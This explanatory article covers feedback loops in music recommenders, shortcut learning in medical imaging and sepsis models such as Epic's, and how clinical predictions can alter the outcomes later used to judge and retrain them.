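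The researchers also followed each simulation month by month at a fixed adoption rate. Individual diversity fell steadily with every algorithm, and they conclude that its apparent increase is illusory. That conclusion seems too strong. On Last.fm, simulated users who relied more on recommendations still had more varied listening after two years than those who relied on them less. Diversity also fell at every adoption rate, including zero, so recommendations cannot be the only cause. The rule for unaided choices probably contributes, because it draws 40% of the candidates from a person's own past favourites.

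Another problem is that the individual Gini coefficient measures how evenly people spread their listening over the artists they play, but not how many artists they play. Someone who used to play one favourite 91 times and nine others once each, and now plays all ten equally, has a much lower coefficient but has discovered no new artists. Barlacchi and colleagues saw this kind of redistribution with one of the Last.fm algorithms.

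A spring 2019 experiment on Spotify found the opposite pattern. Holtz and colleagues compared two sets of podcast suggestions among 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. One group saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country, while the other saw suggestions based on their own music listening. Personalization raised podcasts streamed per user by about 29%. It also made each person's listening less diverse and made listeners differ more from one another. This result is compatible with the retailer's because a popularity list already sends many people to the same few podcasts. Holtz and colleagues also measured diversity by category, such as comedy or news, rather than by title.

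### Recommendations that change what people like

The simulations treat tastes as fixed, but recommendations may alter them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* draws on studies of music to argue that recommendations shape consumers' preferences as well as reflect them. Barlacchi and colleagues review other research finding that recommendations affect how good people think a product is, which may affect how much they are willing to pay.

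Showing listeners predicted ratings makes a recommender's errors hard to detect. Suppose a listener would give a song three stars, but the service displays a prediction of five, which sways the listener to give four. The prediction was wrong by two stars, but the recorded error is only one. The service then trains on the four stars as if they were the listener's own opinion. The more people defer to the displayed number, the more accurate the service appears to be. Asking some listeners to rate songs before they see any prediction would reveal how far off the predictions are.

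In a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, researchers inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most successful. *Leading the Herd astray* reports that the false popularity became real for most songs, though not for the market as a whole. Downloads are weaker evidence of a change in taste than ratings are, since people may have just tried the songs that looked popular.

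In the Spotify experiment, personalized suggestions in one section of the app also seemed to affect what people streamed from other sections. The effects faded quickly once the experiment ended. Two weeks of recommendations apparently changed people's habits for a while without permanently changing their tastes, although years of recommendations might do more.

### Who loses

Among listeners, those with unusual tastes probably lose the most. Fernando Diaz, who has researched recommenders at Microsoft and Spotify, says in Davidson (2021), *Recommendation algorithms could contribute to inequality*, that many simple models aim for good average performance, which makes errors more likely for people from underrepresented groups. If 95 of 100 listeners want rock and five want folk, a service that plays only rock has a high average, satisfying 95% of listeners, but gives the five folk fans nothing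 they want.

Creators lose income when recommenders bury their work, because streaming services typically pay according to how much people listen. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) add that popularity bias can reinforce existing inequalities, such as the underrepresentation of female artists. Jeremy Morris, who studies media, told Davidson that some artists also adjust their songs and the accompanying data to appear higher in search results.

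Recommenders did not create all of this inequality. Nicole Klassen, who worked at a start-up for African artists, told Davidson that Taylor Swift gets more radio airplay in Africa than most local artists. Her complaint was about radio and record labels' budgets, but a recommender trained on listening habits that radio helped form will tend to reproduce those habits.

Narrow recommendations can also hurt platforms. Holtz and colleagues cite an earlier study of Spotify in which people with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. That study was observational, so it may only show that keen listeners explore more. But if variety does keep people subscribed, a service that maximizes short-term streams could lose subscribers over time.

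### When popularity is a good guide

Popularity is still useful information. In Music Lab, the better songs did better on average even when participants could see the download counts, so a popular song is a safer guess than a random one for a listener the service knows nothing about. People may also value hearing what others are hearing. Fleder and Hosanagar note that watching the same films gives people something to discuss.

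Because some listeners prefer hits, Schirmer and colleagues argue that a recommender should match each user's taste for popular or obscure items, rather than recommend fewer popular items to everyone. By this standard, playing obscure songs to someone who prefers chart hits is the same kind of error as playing hits to a collector of rare recordings.

Lee and Hosanagar found that recommendations also increased sales of niche items, but popular items gained more. If niche products sell 100 units and hits sell 900, and recommendations raise these figures to 110 and 1,080, the niche share falls from 10% to about 9%, but the niche sellers are better off. Niche musicians might earn less, however, if a service divides a fixed pot of money by share of plays.

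### Remedies and their costs

Random recommendations do not guarantee a fair result. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a new platform on which all users agree about which creators are better. Users follow a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone they already follow. The researchers call the outcome fair to the third-best creator, for example, if that creator gets at least the third-largest following. The creator with the worst odds got a fair outcome in only 57% of runs when the platform recommended creators in proportion to their followers, and in 58% when it recommended them purely at random.

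Random choice helps little because the order in which users see creators matters. A good creator gains a follower when shown before a better one, but not when shown just after. Jaoua and colleagues therefore divided users into equal groups and showed each group a different ordered pair of creators in the first two rounds, so that each pair appeared equally often in either order. Every creator then got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs, and user satisfaction did not fall.

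The method needs a lot of users. With 100 creators there are 9,900 ordered pairs. If users judge quality correctly 90% of the time, identifying the better creator with 95% confidence takes about 22 users per pair by the paper's formula, or roughly 218,000 users in total. The method also relies on people agreeing about quality, which is more plausible for instructional videos than for music. It helped less when Jaoua and colleagues tested it on platforms where some creators already had an unfair lead.

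Re-ranking takes less work because it only changes the order of the model's suggestions. The popularity discount in Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation is a simple version, and it kept concentration close to its original level. When recommendations had a mild influence on choices, the discount also led consumers to products that suited them better and raised the shop's sales. When the influence was strong, consumers bought recommended products that suited them less well than others they could have found, although they may have saved time searching.

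Calibration adjusts recommendations to each user's history. Matching the average popularity is not enough, because someone who listens half to chart hits and half to obscure recordings may have no interest in the moderately popular songs that would give the right average. Schirmer and colleagues compare the whole spread of popularity in a user's history with the spread in the recommendations. They correct the mismatch by shifting numbers inside the trained model as it produces suggestions, by a different amount for each user. This requires no retraining, and in tests on several datasets it improved the match while preserving recommendation quality.

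Calibration can preserve an old bias because a user's history is partly a product of earlier recommendations. If a service has played someone only hits, that person will seem to prefer hits. Calibration also does not ensure that users hear any particular new song, so it complements exploration but cannot replace it.

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found only 24 that had tested a remedy over repeated retraining, in a simulation or with live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as click rates, and 17% measured only fairness, so most cannot show how much performance is lost by making recommendations fairer. Stoecker and colleagues also cite simulations in which remedies that worked at first failed after further rounds of retraining. A service that adopts a remedy would need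 to keep checking it, ideally by choosing a small share of plays at random.

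## Diagnostic models that learn the wrong signs

A diagnostic model can learn the wrong signs even when every diagnosis in its training data is correct, because an X-ray also contains clues to which scanner took it, how the patient was positioned and what treatment the patient had already received.

### How developers test a model

To build a model that detects pneumonia, engineers collect chest X-rays and label each one, often with software that searches the radiologist's report for the disease. They then split the patients into groups. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 70% of patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. Because the model never trains on the test patients, memorising individual images does not raise its test score.

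The test patients still come from the same hospitals as the training patients, so a shortcut such as a hospital's mark on the image works as well in testing as in training. A high score shows that the model found a pattern that holds at those hospitals, but the pattern may not be a sign of the disease.

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Lowering the threshold for an alert raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The ROC curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

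### The hospital as a sign of pneumonia

Zech's team used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two systems and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. More surprisingly, its AUC was also lower when the Mount Sinai and NIH patients were tested separately, at 0.805 and 0.733 respectively.

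The model did better on the mixed test because it could raise its score by telling the hospitals apart. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that test came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians use to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

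To check whether models exploit this, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. Rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH made the shortcut stronger, and the AUC rose to 0.899 in the standard test, on new patients from the same hospitals, but fell to 0.641 at Indiana.

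Models trained on one hospital's images lost accuracy on the other's. They showed no clear loss at Indiana, but the figures there are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases. Using a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

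A model can also learn to detect a treatment instead of the disease. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray predicts the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on drains could miss collapsed lungs in the emergency department, where patients have not yet had a drain inserted.

### Editing X-rays to expose a shortcut

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained models to detect COVID-19 by taking positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained models the same way, using 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a US hospital. Their models did well on new images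 from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did well on new Spanish images but badly on the first set.

A poor result at a new hospital can have other causes, so the researchers examined which parts of the images the models relied on. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, often highlighted left-right markers and image edges. The team also trained a separate network to turn negative images into convincing positives. This network altered the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also the markers and borders.

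The researchers then edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of an image raised the odds about 700-fold. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Because the edits changed nothing of medical significance, these results are much stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy that the model had learned the wrong signs.

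### Equal scores, different models

In Zech's mixed data, recognising the hospital improved the predictions, so training rewarded it. In other cases, the training data don't determine which sign a model learns. Suppose every ill patient in the training data has both a shadow on the lung and a mark in the corner of the X-ray, and no healthy patient has either. A model that uses only the shadow will score perfectly, and so will one that uses only the mark. If new X-rays don't have the mark, the model that relies on it will miss every ill patient, while the one that uses the shadow will still work.

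The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on a test but behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models had similar AUCs on the standard test, but their results varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training. A difference in spread that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

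Models that use medical records have the same problem. D'Amour's team compared 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury, all with similar test scores. Hospitals usually run routine blood tests in the morning and extra ones at other times for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test reflects the staff's concern as well as the condition of the patient's kidneys. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed tests that were not directly relevant, accuracy fell more in some versions than in others. Two versions that differed only in their random starting values changed their decisions in mostly different cases.

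A test result therefore applies to one trained model, not to the method used to train it. A hospital that validates a model and then installs a retrained version needs to test that version too, even if the developer used the same code and data.

### What an alarm is worth

A model that detects a disease correctly can still become less useful when prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, changes. The table shows 1,000 patients tested by a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

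| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 100 | 10 |
| Ill patients flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 50% | About 8% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value. It falls because there are fewer ill people to find and more healthy people who could trigger false alarms, although the model is equally good at telling the two groups apart. This can mislead a general hospital that buys a model tested at a specialist centre.

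With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, 48% of the alarms from Zech's model trained at Mount Sinai were correct at that hospital, but only 1.4% were correct at NIH. Pneumonia was less common at NIH, which alone would have cut the figure to about 2%, and the model's specificity was also worse there.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18%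 of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, which was 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Distribution shift does not explain the whole gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so some of its measured accuracy could come from detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a different definition and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

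The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a follow-up study, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared both versions in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

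| Version and source of figures | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic | 0.76–0.83 | – | – |
| Version 1, Michigan study of 2021 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Version 1, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Version 2, Epic | 0.83–0.86 | – | – |
| Version 2, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and Epic's figures for it hold up well. But staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. The threshold score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or miss most of its cases. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis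 in that time, 30% of the cases at Michigan. In August 2025, more than 100 health-care organisations were still using version 1.

The way researchers count predictions also affects the result. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 of the model when they used the common method of taking each patient's highest score before sepsis began. When they counted every score separately, the AUC was 0.62, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are probably closer to what a nurse experiences when deciding whether to act on the latest alert.

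### Shortcuts in current models

Newer models learn from far more data, and many handle text as well as images. They still learn shortcuts, though some may be weaker. An older network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 when patients had chest drains and 0.770 when they did not. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. But when the researchers inspected five supposedly drain-free images, three contained a drain, so the measured gap may not be reliable. MedCLIP's predicted probabilities were also higher than the actual rates of disease.

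*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that one large model distinguished abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones partly by detecting wires, such as those of pacemakers and heart monitors. Models that analyse tissue samples also pick up differences between hospitals. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a test of 20 such models on images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the images more by centre than by biology. The review cautions that a model may contain this information without relying on it. When a researcher removed most of the hospital signal from one model's output, the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

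General-purpose models can also find shortcuts in the wording of exam questions. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model scored 80.9% with the accompanying images and 67.6% without them. On 175 questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, it got 37.7% right with the image missing, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

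The researchers then replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones. This should make a question easier, but without images GPT-5's score fell to 20%, which suggests that it had relied on familiar combinations of questions and answers. With images, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, so it was also using the images. In another test, they swapped in images that made a different option correct, and accuracy dropped from 83.3% to 51.7%. Some of that drop may be because the new images were harder to interpret.

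Some models also describe scans that nobody gave them. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model ranked first on a standard chest X-ray test without seeing any images. This could matter in a hospital if a software fault sends the model a patient's details but not the scan. *Hearsay* (2026) found that the diagnoses models produce without the scan vary with the patient's stated demographics.

### Error rates by patient group

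A diagnostic model can perform well on average but poorly for some patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* cites earlier studies in which chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed Black patients. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that a chest X-ray model's performance, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, differed by 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between age groups and 8.7 between racial groups. Radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but the features the model extracted from the images predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. The model could therefore have used race as a shortcut, although this result does not prove that it did.

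*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases. Each case was presented with eight combinations of race and sex and no other changes, to separate the effects of race and sex from those of illness. Basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy, and Black patients were the group most often at a disadvantage. The researchers found no significant differences when they asked the models to reason step by step. This is a simple remedy, though small differences may remain.

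Uneven errors between groups are not inevitable. Wong's team found that version 2 of the Epic model performed similarly across age groups, sexes, races and ethnicities after adjusting for each group's sepsis rate. Underspecification also contributes to uneven errors. D'Amour's team trained ten versions of a model that classifies skin conditions, and their accuracy for one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain. If that result holds up, a developer could reduce a gap between groups by choosing among versions that are equally accurate overall.

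### Doctors use misleading cues too

Defenders of these models can reply that doctors also make more errors with some groups of patients and rely on poor evidence. Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where DeGrave's team worked, remarked that people look for shortcuts just as AI models do. In *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026), a model's accuracy on chest X-rays differed by up to 5.7% between age groups, compared with 11.8% to 14.4% for three human experts. Between racial groups, the gap was 1.2% for the model and 2.7% to 2.9% for the experts. But *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori*, a review, cites other chest X-ray models that underdiagnosed women and Black patients, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists had.

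Using the hospital as evidence can also be reasonable. A doctor at a hospital where a third of X-rays show pneumonia is right to expect it more often. But the doctor knows where the patient is and can adjust after moving to another hospital. A model that infers the ward from the scanner adds nothing to what the doctor already knows, and a doctor who treats its score as independent evidence will count the same fact twice. The reply is still a good reason to compare models with doctors instead of with perfection, but only trials can show whether patients benefit.

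### What outside validation and local testing can detect

Outside validation tests a model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. It can reveal shortcuts that work only at the original hospitals, such as a local marker, but not shortcuts that work everywhere. For example, if doctors at every hospital insert drains for collapsed lungs, a model that detects the drains instead of the condition will still score well. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning carried over from one of their collections to the other, so shortcuts probably raised even the reduced score at new hospitals. A lower score doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut either, since the new hospital may have harder cases or define the disease differently.

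Local testing, on a hospital's own patients, is the best way to find out how many alerts staff will get and how many will be right. It cannot show why a model works, and its results can go out of date. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of X-rays from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which overlapped with the first but continued until January 2022.

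Small samples seriously limit both kinds of test. If a model catches 36 of 40 ill patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 76% to 97%. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital needs about 4,000 patients to find 40 cases, and several times as many to check each patient group separately.

Neither kind of test can be more reliable than its labels. Wong's team counted a case as sepsis only if the patient had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so a case that both the staff and the model missed would not appear as an error. Alerts can also change patients' treatment, which changes the records that researchers use to judge the model.

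Tests aimed at particular shortcuts fill some of these gaps. Developers can edit images, as DeGrave's team did, or check the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. They detected both in a widely available COVID-19 collection but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the Spanish project that supplied DeGrave's positive images, which DeGrave's team had paired with negatives from another collection. Data that pass such a check may therefore need another after developers combine them with other data. These checks find only the kinds of shortcut that someone thought to look for.

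## Predictions that alter the outcomes they are checked against

Medical records show how patients fared under the treatment they received, not how they would have fared with different treatment or none. A model fitted to old records therefore predicts outcomes under old treatment decisions. If doctors change treatment because of its predictions, they change the outcomes too, and the hospital then uses those outcomes to judge and retrain the model.

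### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, generated a rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A later account of the project, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner.

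Suppose pneumonia would kill 20% of asthma patients at home but kills 5% of them in intensive care, and that it kills 10% of patients without asthma. If every asthma patient in the data went to intensive care, a model will correctly learn that their risk was 5%. A hospital that uses the model to decide whom to admit will then send home the patients who most need admission. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients among them also had intensive care. Unlike a shortcut, asthma does affect the outcome, but treatment has reversed the apparent direction of the effect.

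The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each feature, reached 0.77. The researchers still decided against trying the networks on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they had no good way to find others like it, such as a falsely low risk for pregnant women who had also received aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, which had the same asthma problem, because they could correct it by changing one weight.

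Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a more flexible but still readable model to one of the project's datasets, covering 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Experts can delete or redraw a misleading term in the model, but only if they notice it. Any doctor would question a rule that asthma is protective, but might not notice if a model underestimated the risk of a dangerous condition by half.

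### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Doctors sometimes reserve a scarce or burdensome treatment for patients with good prospects. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 30 would die if doctors treated them all and 60 would die if doctors treated none. In the past, doctors treated half of such patients, chosen without regard to their prospects, so 15 of the treated and 30 of the untreated died, 45 in all. A model trained on these records predicts a 45% risk of death for the group. The hospital now withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted risk is above 40%, so it treats none of the next 100 such patients, and 60 of them die.

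Suppose the hospital also has 100 other patients, whose treatment does not change and whose deaths stay at 20. The high-risk group used to account for 45 of 65 deaths and now accounts for 60 of 80, so the model separates patients who die from those who survive better than before, and its AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.71. Although 15 more patients die, anyone monitoring the AUC would think the model was working well.

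In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) assume two groups of patients, a treatment that doctors either give or withhold, and an outcome that either occurs or doesn't. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Since only one group's treatment changes, a change in AUC shows whether that group's outcomes moved away from or towards the other group's.

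| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Treat only patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Treat only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In the top row, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment helps both groups, regardless of how the model performed on the old data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate this with radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a hospital that wants to spare patients with a poor prognosis the side effects would stop treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital would withdraw it from the patients who benefit.

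The theorem does not strictly cover the half-treated group above, though the mechanism is the same. In the team's numerical experiments on invented data, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. This shows that the problem can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does in hospitals.

Calibration is a better warning sign than the AUC. A risk model is calibrated if, for example, about 45% of patients with a predicted risk of 45% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because either treatment has not changed or the change made no difference. In the example, the model predicted 45 deaths and 60 occurred. But staff who see 60 deaths may conclude that their patients have become sicker and retrain the model to predict 60%, which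 will then match the death rate exactly.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining a model could entrench a hospital's decision to withhold ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the paper's hypothetical case, a model gives a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%. The patient dies without it, as do others like them, and after retraining on these deaths the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because they never receive it.

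*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. When doctors stop treatment because they expect a patient to die, the prediction may lead to a death that treatment would have prevented, or it may only change how a dying patient dies. In both cases a death follows a prediction of death, so researchers cannot tell from the record which patients treatment would have saved.

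### Alerts that erase their own evidence

Most alerts are meant to get high-risk patients treated, but when the treatment works, the model's predictions look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Staff treat all 100, and only 10 deteriorate. The alerts were right about 40 patients but appear right about only 10, because the 30 who avoided deterioration through treatment are recorded as having had the warning signs and stayed well.

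A model retrained on this record will assign a 10% risk to patients with the warning signs. If the hospital sends alerts only above 20%, the alerts for these patients will stop, and 40 of the next 100 will deteriorate. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to a country that vaccinates widely against influenza, sees few cases and concludes that it no longer needs the vaccine.

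Further retraining may correct the score and then make it wrong again. Liley and colleagues studied a model that estimates the latest risks perfectly but ignores earlier data, used by staff who intervene more when scores are higher. They proved that scores can either settle or end up alternating between two values. The scores keep alternating if, near the score that retraining would leave unchanged, a rise of one percentage point prompts enough treatment to lower the actual risk by at least one point.

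Scores that settle may not help the patient much either. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. If a score of 60% would trigger full treatment, successive scores are 50%, 17%, 39%, 24% and 34%, before eventually settling at 30%. That score is accurate, since half-strength treatment does produce a 30% risk, but it doesn't show that the patient needed full treatment.

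In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive-care admissions from two US health systems. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the treatments worked, and measured specificity with each model set to catch 90% of cases. A model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% specificity after being retrained once. A fall in specificity from 80% to 60%, for example, would double the false alarms among patients who were going to survive.

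Models also interfered with one another. When the researchers built a model to predict death after one that predicted acute kidney injury was already in use, the new model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide because they reflect assumptions about clinicians and treatments. Hospitals rarely know the real values, so these figures show only how large the problem could be.

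A fall in measured accuracy is therefore ambiguous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment might partly explain poor results like those of the Epic sepsis model at Michigan, though they offer no evidence that it did.

### Why a stable model can be a bad one

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general form. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, *D*. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the deployed model, so it is written *D(θ)*, where *θ* stands for the numbers inside that model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside medicine, a navigation system that predicts the fastest route away from a concert. If enough drivers take that route, it jams and the prediction becomes false.

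A model is stable if it is the best model for the data that result from its use, so that retraining on those data gives the same model again. It is optimal if no other model, once in use, would have a lower average error on the data resulting from that use. A developer can check stability by retraining the model, but checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

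For the group of 100 patients, two predictions are stable under retraining. If the model predicts a 60% risk of death, which is above the 40% cut-off, the hospital withholds treatment, 60 patients die, and the retrained model predicts 60% again. If it predicts 30%, doctors treat everyone, 30 die, and the retrained model predicts 30% again. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but 30 more patients die under the first. Training on the old records leads to that model, because their 45% death rate is above the cut-off.

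Optimal predictions can also be bad for patients if the error measures only accuracy. Suppose 90 of the 100 patients, rather than 60, would die without treatment. If the error is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), a correct prediction of 90% without treatment has an error of 0.09, while a correct prediction of 30% with treatment has an error of 0.21. The model that leads doctors to withhold treatment has the lower error because near-certain deaths are easier to predict.

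Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model change the data only slightly. They also found conditions under which stable and optimal models lie close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the only stable model can be the worst one. In one version of the paper's example, a model is a single number *θ* between −1 and 1, its data always equal 0.75*θ*, and its loss on a data point *z* is −*θz* + *θ*²/2. Each retraining multiplies *θ* by 0.75, so *θ* shrinks towards zero. The model's loss on its own data is −0.25*θ*², which is highest at zero, so every round of retraining makes the model worse.

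*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for continually updating a model converges to stability, no matter how the model affects the data. A hospital therefore has little reason to feel reassured when its model stops changing.

### Estimating what would have happened

A causal model can predict each patient's risk with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this approach, which researchers call prediction under intervention. For the group of 100, it would give a risk of 30% with treatment and 60% without, so a doctor could see that treatment helps.

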